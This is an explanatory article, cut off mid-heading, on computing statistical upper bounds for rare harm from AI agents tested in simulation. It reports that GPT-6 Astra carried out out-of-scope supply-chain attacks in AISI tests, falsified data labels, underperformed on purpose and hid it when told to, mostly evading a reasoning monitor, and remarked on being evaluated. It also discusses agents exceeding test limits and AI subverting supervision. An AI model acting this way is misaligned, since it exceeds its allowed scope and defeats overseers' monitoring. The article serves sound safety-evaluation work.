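# Statistical guarantees on rare harm from AI agents, estimated from simulated multi-step runs

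## What is estimated, and where the error comes from

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. A coding agent, for example, reads files, runs commands, edits a repository and queries databases, often unsupervised for long stretches. Some of these actions can do damage, and developers want to know how much before release. One approach is to run the agent many times in a simulation of its working environment, record the harm in each run, and use these records to compute an upper limit on the average harm to expect in real use. Most of the statistics is old and well understood, but the problem is hard because serious harm is rare and occasionally enormous, and because no simulator matches the real world exactly.

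Developers already do something like this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations from an earlier model, regenerates the next reply with the model it plans to release, and counts the misbehaviour. For coding agents, the study used roughly 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees, each of which could involve hundreds of tool calls. A second language model supplied the tools' replies, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems might cause the damage the researchers were trying to forecast.

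In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point to insurers, certifiers, deployment approvers and courts, who need a stated loss, with evidence and uncertainty, before an agent acts. They mention a provider that separated its development databases from its production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has put a version of the problem on its research agenda. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* asks how to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no property of a model's output when that probability is "too small to estimate by random sampling", wording taken from Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The concern is that an AI system intent on subverting human supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision will predictably fail, which a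 benchmark of ordinary size would miss. Wu and Hilton add that when a probability is far below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always zero, so 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ look the same.

### Episodes, harm and expected harm

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company tests its coding agent in 3,000 simulated episodes. An episode, or run, is one complete attempt at a task, from the first input until the agent stops. Its trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions. The company cuts off every simulated episode at 200 tool calls, and this limit is the horizon, T.

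Harm, written H, is a non-negative number assigned to each episode. Here it is the dollars lost, such as the cost of an engineer's time restoring a deleted branch or the cost of destroyed customer records. The company clips H at a cap, B, of $1 million, meaning that it counts any larger loss as exactly $1 million. It records no harm in any of the 3,000 episodes and wants to know what it can conclude with 95% confidence.

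The quantity to estimate is the expected harm, the average of H over the distribution of episodes in deployment. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) separates two sources of randomness, the starting conditions of an episode and the chance events that follow. For the coding agent, the starting conditions are the user's request and the state of the repository, and the later chance events include the model's random choice of words and any network failures. Expected harm averages over both sources. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) fixes a single prompt and lets only the model's output vary. This addresses a valid but narrower question, and a bound for one prompt does not apply to the mix of prompts that users will send.

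Evaluators often record harm only as yes or no, with H equal to 1 for a harmful episode and 0 for a harmless one. Expected harm is then the harm probability, p, the chance that an episode is harmful. Uesato et al. and Nazeri et al. both work in this simplest case.

A person or an automated grader also has to assign each episode a harm value, H. Williams and colleagues used a language model as the grader, and caution that their reported rates are outputs of a fixed measurement procedure that may be imperfect. If the grader overlooks a leaked password, H is zero for that episode, and later statistical analysis can't correct the error.

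### What an upper confidence bound guarantees

An upper confidence bound is computed from the runs by a procedure that gives a number above the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true value is. With 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If 3,000 episodes are all harmless, the usual procedure gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the harm probability, because an agent that causes harm in 0.1% of its episodes would cause no harm in 3,000 episodes just under 5% of the time.

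The 95% is the procedure's probability, before anyone has seen the data, of producing a bound that holds. It is not the probability that this particular agent's harm probability is below 0.1%. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call confusing the two the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. They quote Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, asking whether the computed interval contains the true value with the stated probability and replying that the answer is "obviously in the negative".

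Suppose 1,000 agents each have a true harm probability of 0.12% and are each tested for 3,000 episodes. About 27 of them will cause no harm in testing and receive an upper bound of 0.1%, which is below the true probability. The other 973 or so will have at least one harmful episode and receive a bound of about 0.16% or more, which is above it. The procedure is therefore wrong for about 2.7% of the agents, which is within its 5% allowance, but it is wrong for every agent that caused no harm in testing.

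The 5% limit applies to all the evaluations together. If an approver releases only the agents with clean records, the share of false bounds among the released agents can be much higher than 5%, because the approver is selecting on the result. Calculating the probability that a particular agent is safe requires an assumption, made before the test, about how common safe agents are. The statistician Arthur Bowley made much the same objection when Neyman presented his theory. As Morey and colleagues report, he thought the theory told one only that either the parameter is within the limits or something improbable has happened.

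*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found misreadings of confidence intervals in every population investigated, including people with long experience. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) adds that the stated coverage applies to a long sequence of intervals computed from valid models. For the coding agent, a valid model means at least that the 3,000 episodes are independent draws from the distribution the company cares about. Simulated episodes are drawn from the simulator's distribution, so the 95% applies to that distribution.

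### Three questions about one agent

People discussing agent risk often conflate three questions whose answers can differ greatly: how likely a harmful episode is, how large the average harm is, and how bad the worst outcome will be in a deployment of, say, a million episodes.

Two more invented agents both have a harm probability of 0.001 per episode. Each of Agent A's harmful episodes wastes $200 of an engineer's time. So do 99% of Agent B's, but the other 1% each destroy a production database at a cost of $1 million. Agent A's expected harm is 0.001 × $200, or $0.20 per episode. Agent B's is 0.001 × (0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), or about $10.20, roughly fifty times as much. A test of 3,000 episodes would probably not reveal the difference, because each agent would probably cause a handful of $200 losses and the chance of Agent B destroying a database during the test is only about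 3%.

A bound on the probability of harm is of limited use unless we also know how bad the harm can be. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that judges one at-fault accident to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. By that judgment, a car with a crash probability above 10⁻⁸ per mile is worse than no car, even if ordinary test drives would almost never reveal a problem.

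The third question involves the volume of use. Over a million episodes, Agent A would cost about $200,000 in small sums. Agent B would destroy about ten databases, and almost certainly at least one. An agent with a harm probability of one in a million would pass the 3,000-episode test 99.7% of the time, but would still have a 63% chance of at least one harmful episode in the million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls low-probability events under large-scale use "eventual certainties", which is only a slight exaggeration.

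*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two risks for a set of n queries. "Aggregate risk" is the probability that at least one query produces the bad behaviour when the model answers each query once. "Worst-query risk" is the highest probability of the behaviour for any single query in the set. A developer worried about one catastrophic answer may care more about either of these than about the average risk across queries.

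Current methods can only estimate rates well above those of the rarest harms. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, in the company's experiments, the lowest rate its method could estimate was about one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would still occur about five times in a million messages.

Which of the three to report depends partly on what the reader must decide. An insurer setting a premium needs the mean loss, while a hospital or a bank may care mainly about the worst case. The framework of Zhao and colleagues allows the distribution of losses to be summarised by the harm probability, the mean, or the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The mean is the natural starting point because it includes the harm probability as a special case and, multiplied by the number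 of episodes, gives the expected total loss.

### Five terms

Five quantities together limit the expected harm in the world. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the simulated runs,

**real expected harm ≤ average clipped harm in simulation + sampling error + B × simulation gap in total variation + B × chance that a deployed run outlasts T + clipping remainder**

The average clipped harm is the plain average loss over the simulated runs, with every loss above B counted as B. For the coding agent, it is zero.

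Sampling error arises because another 3,000 runs might have gone worse. Even if none of the 3,000 runs caused harm, the harm probability in the simulator might still be as high as 0.1%, and each harmful episode might cost the full $1 million. The allowance for sampling error is therefore about $1,000 per episode, or $1 billion over a million episodes. The true figure is probably far lower, but these runs cannot show that without further assumptions about the agent.

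The simulation gap is the difference between expected harm in the simulator and in deployment. It is limited by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. If the distance between simulated and deployed trajectories, up to step T, is 0.001, then as many as one deployed episode in 1,000 could be a disaster with no counterpart in the simulator. Each such episode adds at most B to the clipped harm, so the gap is at most B times the distance. Zhao and colleagues use an allowance of the same form for harm recorded as yes or no, where B is 1.

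The fourth term covers horizon truncation. Simulated runs stop at 200 tool calls, but deployed runs may continue, and the simulation provides no information about what the agent does after that point. The inequality therefore assigns the full cap to every deployed run longer than 200 calls.

The clipping remainder is the expected harm above the cap, which clipping discards. With a cap of $1 million, if an episode causes $3 million in harm, the first $1 million counts as clipped harm and the other $2 million counts toward the remainder. The inequality does not bound the remainder, which is infinite for some distributions of harm.

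The table gives invented figures for all five, in dollars per episode, assuming a total variation distance of 0.001 and a 0.2% chance that a deployed run lasts more than 200 calls. The last column assumes the company runs ten times as many episodes and again sees no harm.

| Term | 3,000 runs | 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average clipped harm in simulation | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling error | 1,000 | 100 |
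| B × simulation gap in total variation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B × chance that a deployed run outlasts T | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Clipping remainder | 500 | 500 |
| Upper limit on real expected harm | 4,500 | 3,600 |

Using ten times as much computing lowered the limit by a fifth. More runs reduce only the sampling error in the estimate of the simulator's average. They do not affect the last three terms, and the 95% confidence does not cover the figures the company enters for them.

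A distance of 0.001 is also a very optimistic assumption about the simulator. At 0.05, the third term alone would be $50,000 per episode, and the choice between 3,000 and 30,000 runs would hardly matter. There is some evidence that simulator error usually matters more than the number of runs. When Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with what happened after release, most of the largest errors seemed to come from mismatches between the simulated and real environments.

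The limit is probably loose because it adds up separate worst cases as though they all occurred together. A high figure may therefore mean only that the company knows little about its simulator, or about how long its customers will leave the agent running, and doesn't prove that the agent is dangerous.

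## Counting harmful runs

Sampling error, the only part of the error that more runs reduce, is easiest to calculate when each run is recorded as harmful or not. The test then uses only the number of runs, n, and the number of harmful runs, k.

### The rule of three

If the episodes are independent and each is harmful with probability p, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 episodes, that chance is 22% when p is 0.0005, 5% when p is 0.001 and only 0.25% when p is 0.002. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against 0.002 and weak evidence against 0.0005. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record has dropped to δ. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = δ gives

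**p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)**

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so the bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 2.996. Statisticians round this to 3 and call the resulting bound, 3/n, the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the numerator is about 4.6, so reaching the same bound takes about 50% more runs.

For the coding agent, 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) is 0.000998, which gives the earlier figure of 0.1%. If customers then run a million episodes, the test does not rule out about 1,000 harmful ones. OpenAI cautions in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

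### When some runs are harmful

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general version in 1934. Their upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer harmful episodes has dropped to δ:

**Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ**

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. With k = 0, the sum has one term, (1 − p)ⁿ, and the equation reduces to the one above. For larger k, the solution is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which software can compute. For 3,000 episodes at 95% confidence, the results are as follows.

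| Harmful episodes | Observed rate | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100% |
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.158% |
| 2 | 0.067% | 0.210% |
| 3 | 0.100% | 0.258% |
| 10 | 0.333% | 0.565% |

The usual bound based on the normal distribution, the observed rate plus 1.645 standard errors, fails when there are no harmful episodes, because the observed rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, which makes the bound zero. The Clopper–Pearson bound avoids this problem, and its error rate never exceeds δ. The error rate is often somewhat below δ because the count k can only be a whole number.

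Both calculations assume that the company fixed n in advance, since checking the results as the runs accumulate requires different bounds. They also assume that the company tests only one version of the agent. Suppose instead that after each harmful run the company adjusts the agent and starts a new test of 3,000 runs, until a test has no harmful runs. If none of the adjustments helps and p stays at 0.1%, each version has a 5% chance of passing. By the fourteenth version, there is a 51% chance that at least one has passed, and a reader who sees only the passing test would take it for ordinary evidence.

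### Why small probabilities need so many runs

To show that p is below some target ε, the company needs about 3/ε clean runs, which is 30,000 runs for one in 10,000 and 3 million for one in a million. Better statistics cannot reduce this by much if the procedure looks only at which runs were harmful. If such a procedure certifies that p is below ε after n clean runs, it will wrongly certify an agent with p exactly equal to ε with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep the chance of that error below δ, n must be at least about ln(1/δ)/ε. Using substantially fewer runs requires something more, such as prior evidence or a way of sampling that makes failures more common.

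The company has to simulate 3 million episodes to be 95% confident that a deployment of a million will cause, on average, less than one harmful episode. It needs about 58 million to have the same confidence that the chance of even one harmful episode is at most 5%. If each simulated episode cost $1, a large developer could probably afford the 3 million, but few would pay for 58 million on every release.

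Uesato and colleagues ran into the problem with a simulated humanoid robot whose task was to stay standing. The robot fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need over 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. That was more episodes than were used to train it. When they compared 50 versions of the robot saved during training, 36 had not fallen once by the end of the random tests, so there was no way to tell from those tests which of the 36 was most reliable.

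Software engineers faced the same arithmetic by the early 1990s. Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of flight. Demonstrating that by the rule of three takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method would make such testing feasible. One proposed solution was to write several versions of a program separately and multiply their failure rates. Butler and Finelli objected that this assumes the versions fail independently, which no feasible experiment could confirm at such low rates.

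In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a manufacturer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

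Simulated agents are easier to test than cars and aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel and a simulated failure hurts nobody. This makes testing much faster, but it still takes the same number of runs.

### What prior evidence can save

The usual reply is that testers always have some evidence about an agent's safety before the test begins. For example, the agent's predecessor may have worked for a year without incident, or a permission system may block destructive commands. A Bayesian analysis can express this evidence as a prior distribution over p, then update it with the test results.

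In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that an assessor who starts with almost no opinion about a system, and then sees it run t hours without a failure, should give it only a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. The equivalent for episodes starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean episodes, the probability that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the coding agent, this gives 50% for the next 3,001 episodes and 0.3% for the next million. These probabilities are low largely because the uniform prior gives only a 0.1% chance that p is below 0.001.

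A more favourable prior reduces the number of runs needed. If the earlier evidence is worth b clean runs, the bound after n new clean runs is about 3/(b + n). For 3,000 new runs to give a bound of one in 10,000, the earlier evidence must be worth about 27,000 runs. But that evidence alone would give a bound of about 1.1 in 10,000, so the company would have to believe nearly the whole conclusion before testing anything. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software. To conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, someone has to start out believing roughly that.

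Other priors look more generous. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a permission system makes the harm impossible, so that p is zero, and allows a 10% chance that the system is faulty. What 3,000 clean runs are worth then depends on how often a faulty system would let harm through:

- If a fault could leave p anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, the probability of a fault falls from 10% to about one in 27,000.
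- If a fault would cause harm in only one episode in 10,000, it falls from 10% to 7.6%.

The test results are identical in both cases. Nearly all the first developer's confidence comes from assuming a fault would be easy to see, which is a poor assumption about an agent that might misbehave only in unusual circumstances. An assessor who specifies only that p is below ε with 90% probability, without saying how the other 10% is distributed, is not guaranteed to learn anything from a clean record. That 10% could all lie just above ε, where a clean record is almost as likely as at ε itself.

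The Bayesian reply is correct, but it means evaluators must defend a prior instead of running more episodes. That may be worthwhile for an agent with a long record and few changes. The prior is harder to defend for a new model, because the test is partly meant to check whether the model resembles its predecessor.

### Runs that share a scenario

Evaluators often write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times. Suppose the company's 3,000 episodes come from 100 scenarios run 30 times each. If one scenario contains a misleading instruction that could lead the agent to delete a database, the agent may delete it in several of that scenario's 30 runs. The other 99 scenarios don't test how the agent responds to that instruction.

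The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if all runs of a scenario always end the same way. With m runs per scenario, the variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

With 30 runs per scenario and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3, or 9.7, so the 3,000 runs give about as much information about the average as 309 independent ones. Repeating the same 100 scenarios more often would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent runs can never exceed 100/0.3, or about 333. Running 3,000 different scenarios once each would take the same amount of computing and remove the problem, but someone would have to write the additional scenarios.

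Putting 309 into the rule of three raises the bound from 0.1% to about 1%. This is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the chance of a clean record depends on how harm probabilities vary across scenarios. If they follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 0.45%. Without any assumption about the correlation, the company can guarantee only a bound of 3%, the same as it would get from 100 independent observations. That bound covers the worst case, in which each scenario either always leads to harm or never does, so 29 of its 30 runs add no information.

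The company cannot estimate ρ from its own test, because 3,000 harmless runs contain no information about whether harmful ones would cluster. Runs of an earlier, less reliable agent could suggest a value if the new agent fails in similar ways. AISI has released HiBayES, a framework for Bayesian modelling of evaluations with this kind of nested structure, but such a model also depends on a prior when the data contain no failures.

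Events within a run can also be dependent. AISI reviewed 122 runs of a cyber evaluation in which agents had access to the live internet, and identified 19 cases of agents acting beyond the limits of the test. All 19 came from 10 runs. The binomial calculation should count the 10 runs rather than the 19 cases, because actions in the same run are not separate trials.

### What the grader misses

A grader that overlooks some harmful runs makes the bound too low. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful runs that it flags. If it never flags a harmless run, the probability that it flags a run is s × p. When it flags nothing, the bound therefore applies to s × p, and the company has to divide by s to get a bound on p. With a sensitivity of 80%, the coding agent's bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. With 50%, it doubles to 0.2%.

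False alarms are less serious because they can only raise the bound, and a person can check each flagged run and discard the mistakes. But checking flagged runs does not find the harmful runs that the grader passed.

The grader's sensitivity is uncertain. Suppose the company gives the grader 50 runs known to be harmful and it flags 45. The observed sensitivity is 90%, but the exact lower bound, allowing a 2.5% chance of error, is 78%. Allowing another 2.5% chance of error for the 3,000 runs gives an upper limit of 0.123% on the flagged rate. Dividing that by 0.78 gives an upper limit of 0.157% on the rate of harmful runs. This limit holds with 95% confidence if the 50 known cases are about as hard to spot as the harm the agent would really cause, but planted examples are often more obvious.

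Sensitivity can also fall when the agent changes. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), from AISI, describes tools for detecting when a model states that its environment is simulated. The tools sometimes missed these statements in full transcripts because GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. AISI responded partly by assessing each message and block of reasoning separately.

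The problem is worse when an agent hides what it is doing. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, summarises tests from OpenAI's system card in which testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and conceal it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of such cases on one benchmark and none on another. These tests were deliberately adversarial and covered a different kind of misbehaviour, but they give an idea of how low sensitivity can be. At a sensitivity of 11%, 3,000 clean grades would put an upper limit of 0.9% on p, and at a sensitivity of zero they would put no limit on it.

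### Many kinds of harm

A developer usually checks for more than one kind of harm, such as data loss, leaked passwords and unauthorised payments. If it reports a separate 95% bound for each of 20 kinds, one bound in 20 may be wrong on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one could be as high as 64%. The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of bounds. For 20 kinds of harm with no cases in 3,000 runs, each bound becomes ln(400)/3,000, or 0.2%. With 100 kinds, it is 0.25%. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of kinds, so the correction loosens it much less than correlation between runs does.

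If none of the 3,000 runs shows any harm, the company doesn't need the correction. It can count a run as harmful if any of the 20 kinds occurs, which gives a single bound of 0.1% on the chance of any harm. No single kind can be more likely than harm of any kind, so the bound applies to all 20 at once. The correction matters when one kind is fairly common and the others never appear. Thirty runs with trivial wasted work would raise the combined bound above 1%, and the company would then want separate bounds for the serious kinds. It could still combine the serious kinds into one category, as long as it chooses them before seeing the results.

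### GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber tests

In September 2026, AISI published a test similar in form to the coding agent's, though failures were common. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra and earlier OpenAI models difficult cybersecurity challenges and recorded whether the models attacked third-party software projects outside the assigned scope. Other language models simulated the whole environment, and AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The test had 100 generated scenarios, each run five times with a limit of 200 turns. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests, in none (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026).

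One hundred scenarios with five runs each make 500 runs, and Astra's 29.2% is exactly 146 of them. No whole number of harmful runs out of 500 gives a rate that rounds to 6.3%, so Sol probably had slightly fewer runs in total; 31 harmful runs out of 492 would fit. If these counts are right, the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are about 25% to 33% for Astra and 4% to 9% for Sol.

These intervals treat all the runs as independent. If the within-scenario correlation were 0.3, five runs per scenario would give a design effect of 2.2, and 500 runs would provide only as much information as about 227 independent runs. The intervals would widen to roughly 23% to 36% and 4% to 11%. They still would not overlap, so the difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance. The measured attack rates may be somewhat too low for both models, because some runs stopped before they had finished.

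The zero for GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret. If the smaller set had contained 50 runs (an invented number), finding no misbehaviour would still have been consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8%, not far below Sol's observed 6.3%. A developer who based a prior for GPT-5.5's successors on that zero would have expected too little misbehaviour from both.

The AISI report gives exact counts for ten of the scenarios. Astra carried out a complete attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. The 95% intervals for the two rates are 37% to 66% and 2% to 20%, so the added sentence almost certainly helped. But AISI chose these ten scenarios because Astra had misbehaved most often in them in early testing, so the 52% rate in the first set of runs is not an estimate for cybersecurity challenges in general,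 let alone for ordinary use.

Gooding reports further counts from OpenAI's system card. Some come from an earlier version of AISI's test. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, recorded how often Astra falsified data labels in a simulated research task. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted flags for serious misbehaviour. The table gives the one-sided exact bound for each count, assuming that the runs are independent and that each of OpenAI's flags came from a separate task.

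| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Harmful runs | Runs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope attack, internet access not addressed | 60 | 499 | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| Out-of-scope attack, internet access prohibited | 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 1.25% |
| False labels, no explanation of the harm | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| False labels, harm explained | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 0.015% |
| Serious flags on internal coding tasks | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.083% |

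An explicit prohibition cut the attack rate by a factor of 30. The probability of harm therefore depends on both the agent and its instructions, so if a company tests with careful instructions, the resulting bound doesn't apply to customers who write careless ones.

The smallest bound in the table, 0.015%, comes from 20,000 runs of a single research task. The bound is good for that task if the grader caught every false label, but the runs count as only one scenario as evidence about the range of tasks users might set. Apollo was also cautious because Astra often remarked that it was being evaluated and because there were only three days for testing. Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

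## Bounding average harm when its maximum is known

The binomial bound does not account for how bad each harmful run was. If three of the coding agent's 3,000 episodes each cost $200, the Clopper–Pearson bound on p is 0.258%. Without using the amounts, the only safe way to convert this to dollars is to assume that every harmful episode costs the full $1 million. This gives an upper limit of about $2,580 per episode, even though the losses in the test totaled $600. A concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true average, can use the amounts themselves.

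The inequalities below all require harm to be at least zero and at most B, a known maximum. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) explains why some such limit is necessary. Without one, a loss with a small probability could always be large enough to make a claimed bound on the mean false. (A later section deals with harm that has no known maximum.) For the coding agent, B is the $1 million cap, so the bounds apply to clipped harm in the simulator. Suppose the company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that average clipped harm is at most $1,000 per episode.

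### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding published the best-known inequality of this kind in 1963. For n independent runs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

**expected harm ≤ average observed harm + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)**

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the usual proof. It multiplies the gap between the sample total and its expected value by a constant and takes the exponential. It then applies Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean. The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor per run. Because the runs are independent, the mean of this product equals the product of the factors' means, and B alone gives a bound on each of those means.

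With 3,000 harmless runs, the formula gives a limit of about $22,300 per episode. To lower the limit to $1,000, the company needs about 1.5 million harmless runs. It needs so many because the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving the limit takes four times as many.

Hoeffding's inequality is this loose because it uses only the average and the range of the data. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) point out in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* that this amounts to assuming the largest possible variance. For the coding agent, that is the variance it would have if it lost $1 million in half its episodes and nothing in the other half, which 3,000 harmless runs would make extremely unlikely.

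### What the variance adds

Bernstein's inequality replaces the worst-case variance with the true one. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derive this version from a close relative, Bennett's inequality:

**expected harm ≤ average observed harm + σ × √(2 ln(1/δ) / n) + B × ln(1/δ) / 3n**

Here σ is the true standard deviation of harm per episode. B now appears only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Rare harm usually has a small σ. For example, the earlier Agent B, which destroys a $1 million database once in 100,000 episodes, has a standard deviation of about $3,160, while Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes $500,000.

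If the company knew that the standard deviation σ was $3,160, then 3,000 harmless runs would give a limit of about $474, which is better than the target. But it's hard to see how the company could know this. If each episode costs either nothing or $1 million, a standard deviation of $3,160 means that harm occurs about once in 100,000 episodes, so the expected harm is about $10 per episode. Assuming a value for σ is therefore almost the same as assuming the expected harm, which is what the company is trying to bound.

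A weaker bound on the variance requires no extra assumption. Since no loss exceeds B, the variance is at most B times the expected harm. Substituting this into Bernstein's inequality and solving for the expected harm gives a limit of about 2.62 × B × ln(1/δ)/n after n harmless runs. The limit is about $2,620 after 3,000 runs and falls to $1,000 after about 7,900. Most of the improvement over 1.5 million runs comes from the fact that a bounded loss with a tiny mean must also have a small variance.

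Maurer and Pontil's own contribution was an empirical Bernstein bound, which estimates the variance from the same runs:

**expected harm ≤ average observed harm + s × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + 7B × ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1)**

If no run caused harm, the sample standard deviation, s, is zero, but σ may still be positive. Maurer and Pontil therefore use half of δ for an upper bound on σ and the other half for the bound on the mean. After 3,000 harmless runs, their bound on σ is about $49,600. With that value, the σ term in Bernstein's inequality is about $2,460 and the last term is $410, so the limit on average harm is $2,870. The company needs about 8,600 harmless runs to lower the limit to $1,000.

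Estimating the variance helps much less when harm is common. In *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, Zhang and Kang apply both bounds to a coding agent whose output was unsafe 14.2% of the time on 1,200 programming tasks. They report an upper bound of 17.1% from Hoeffding and 15.7% from empirical Bernstein. But their formulas, which use slightly different constants, give about 18.1% for both if all 1,200 tasks were used, and more if fewer were. The reported advantage of empirical Bernstein is therefore not reliable evidence for the method, although its advantage for rare harm follows from the mathematics.

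### Betting against a claimed average

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) obtains tighter bounds by treating the test as a gambling game. Suppose someone claims that the agent's expected harm is M, say $1,000, and the company wants to show that it is lower. The one-sided version of the game goes as follows.

1. The company starts with a balance of 1 in play money.
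2. Before each run, it chooses a share, c, of the balance to put at risk. It may use the results of earlier runs to decide, but not the result of the next one.
3. If the run causes harm H, the company multiplies its balance by 1 + c(M − H)/(B − M). The balance grows when harm is below M and shrinks when harm is above it.
4. If the balance ever reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at 95% confidence, the company rejects the claim.
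5. The company plays the same game against every other possible value of M, using the same runs. Its upper confidence bound is the lowest value it has rejected.

If the expected harm is M, then M − H averages zero, so no betting strategy makes money on average. If the expected harm is above M, the company tends to lose money. A large balance is therefore evidence that the expected harm is below M.

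Suppose the company puts its whole balance at risk on each run. If the claimed average is $1,000, each harmless run multiplies the balance by 1,000,000/999,000, or about 1.001. The balance is 2.72 after 1,000 harmless runs and 7.40 after 2,000, and it passes 20 on run 2,995. A run that costs $200 still increases the balance, because $200 is less than the claimed average. With three $200 losses in 3,000 runs, the bound is $998, the same to the nearest dollar as with no losses, whereas counting harmful runs gave $2,580.

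With this strategy, one loss of $1 million reduces the balance to zero, and the company can never win it back. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest limiting the share of the balance at risk to a half or three quarters. The table shows the effect over 3,000 runs, with the bound calculated from the final balance.

| Share at risk | Bound, all runs harmless | Bound, one $1 million loss | Harmless runs needed for $1,000 |
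|---|---|---|---|
| All | $998 | None below $1 million | 2,995 |
| Three quarters | $1,330 | $1,946 | 3,992 |
| Half | $1,994 | $2,456 | 5,987 |

The figure of about 3,000 runs depends on a bet that is ideal only if no run goes badly wrong. A company that expects an occasional large loss should bet only part of its stake. It has to choose that share before seeing the result of each run, but may adjust it based on earlier runs. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set each bet from the variance of the earlier runs, betting more when harm has varied little.

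Hoeffding's inequality corresponds to a similar game with odds that are usually worse than fair, so the balance tends to shrink even when the claim is true. Betting bounds are tighter partly because they remove this disadvantage. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, they clearly outperformed both Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein, especially for data with low variance and a lopsided distribution. Harm that is nearly always zero is an extreme case of such data.

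### Checking after every run

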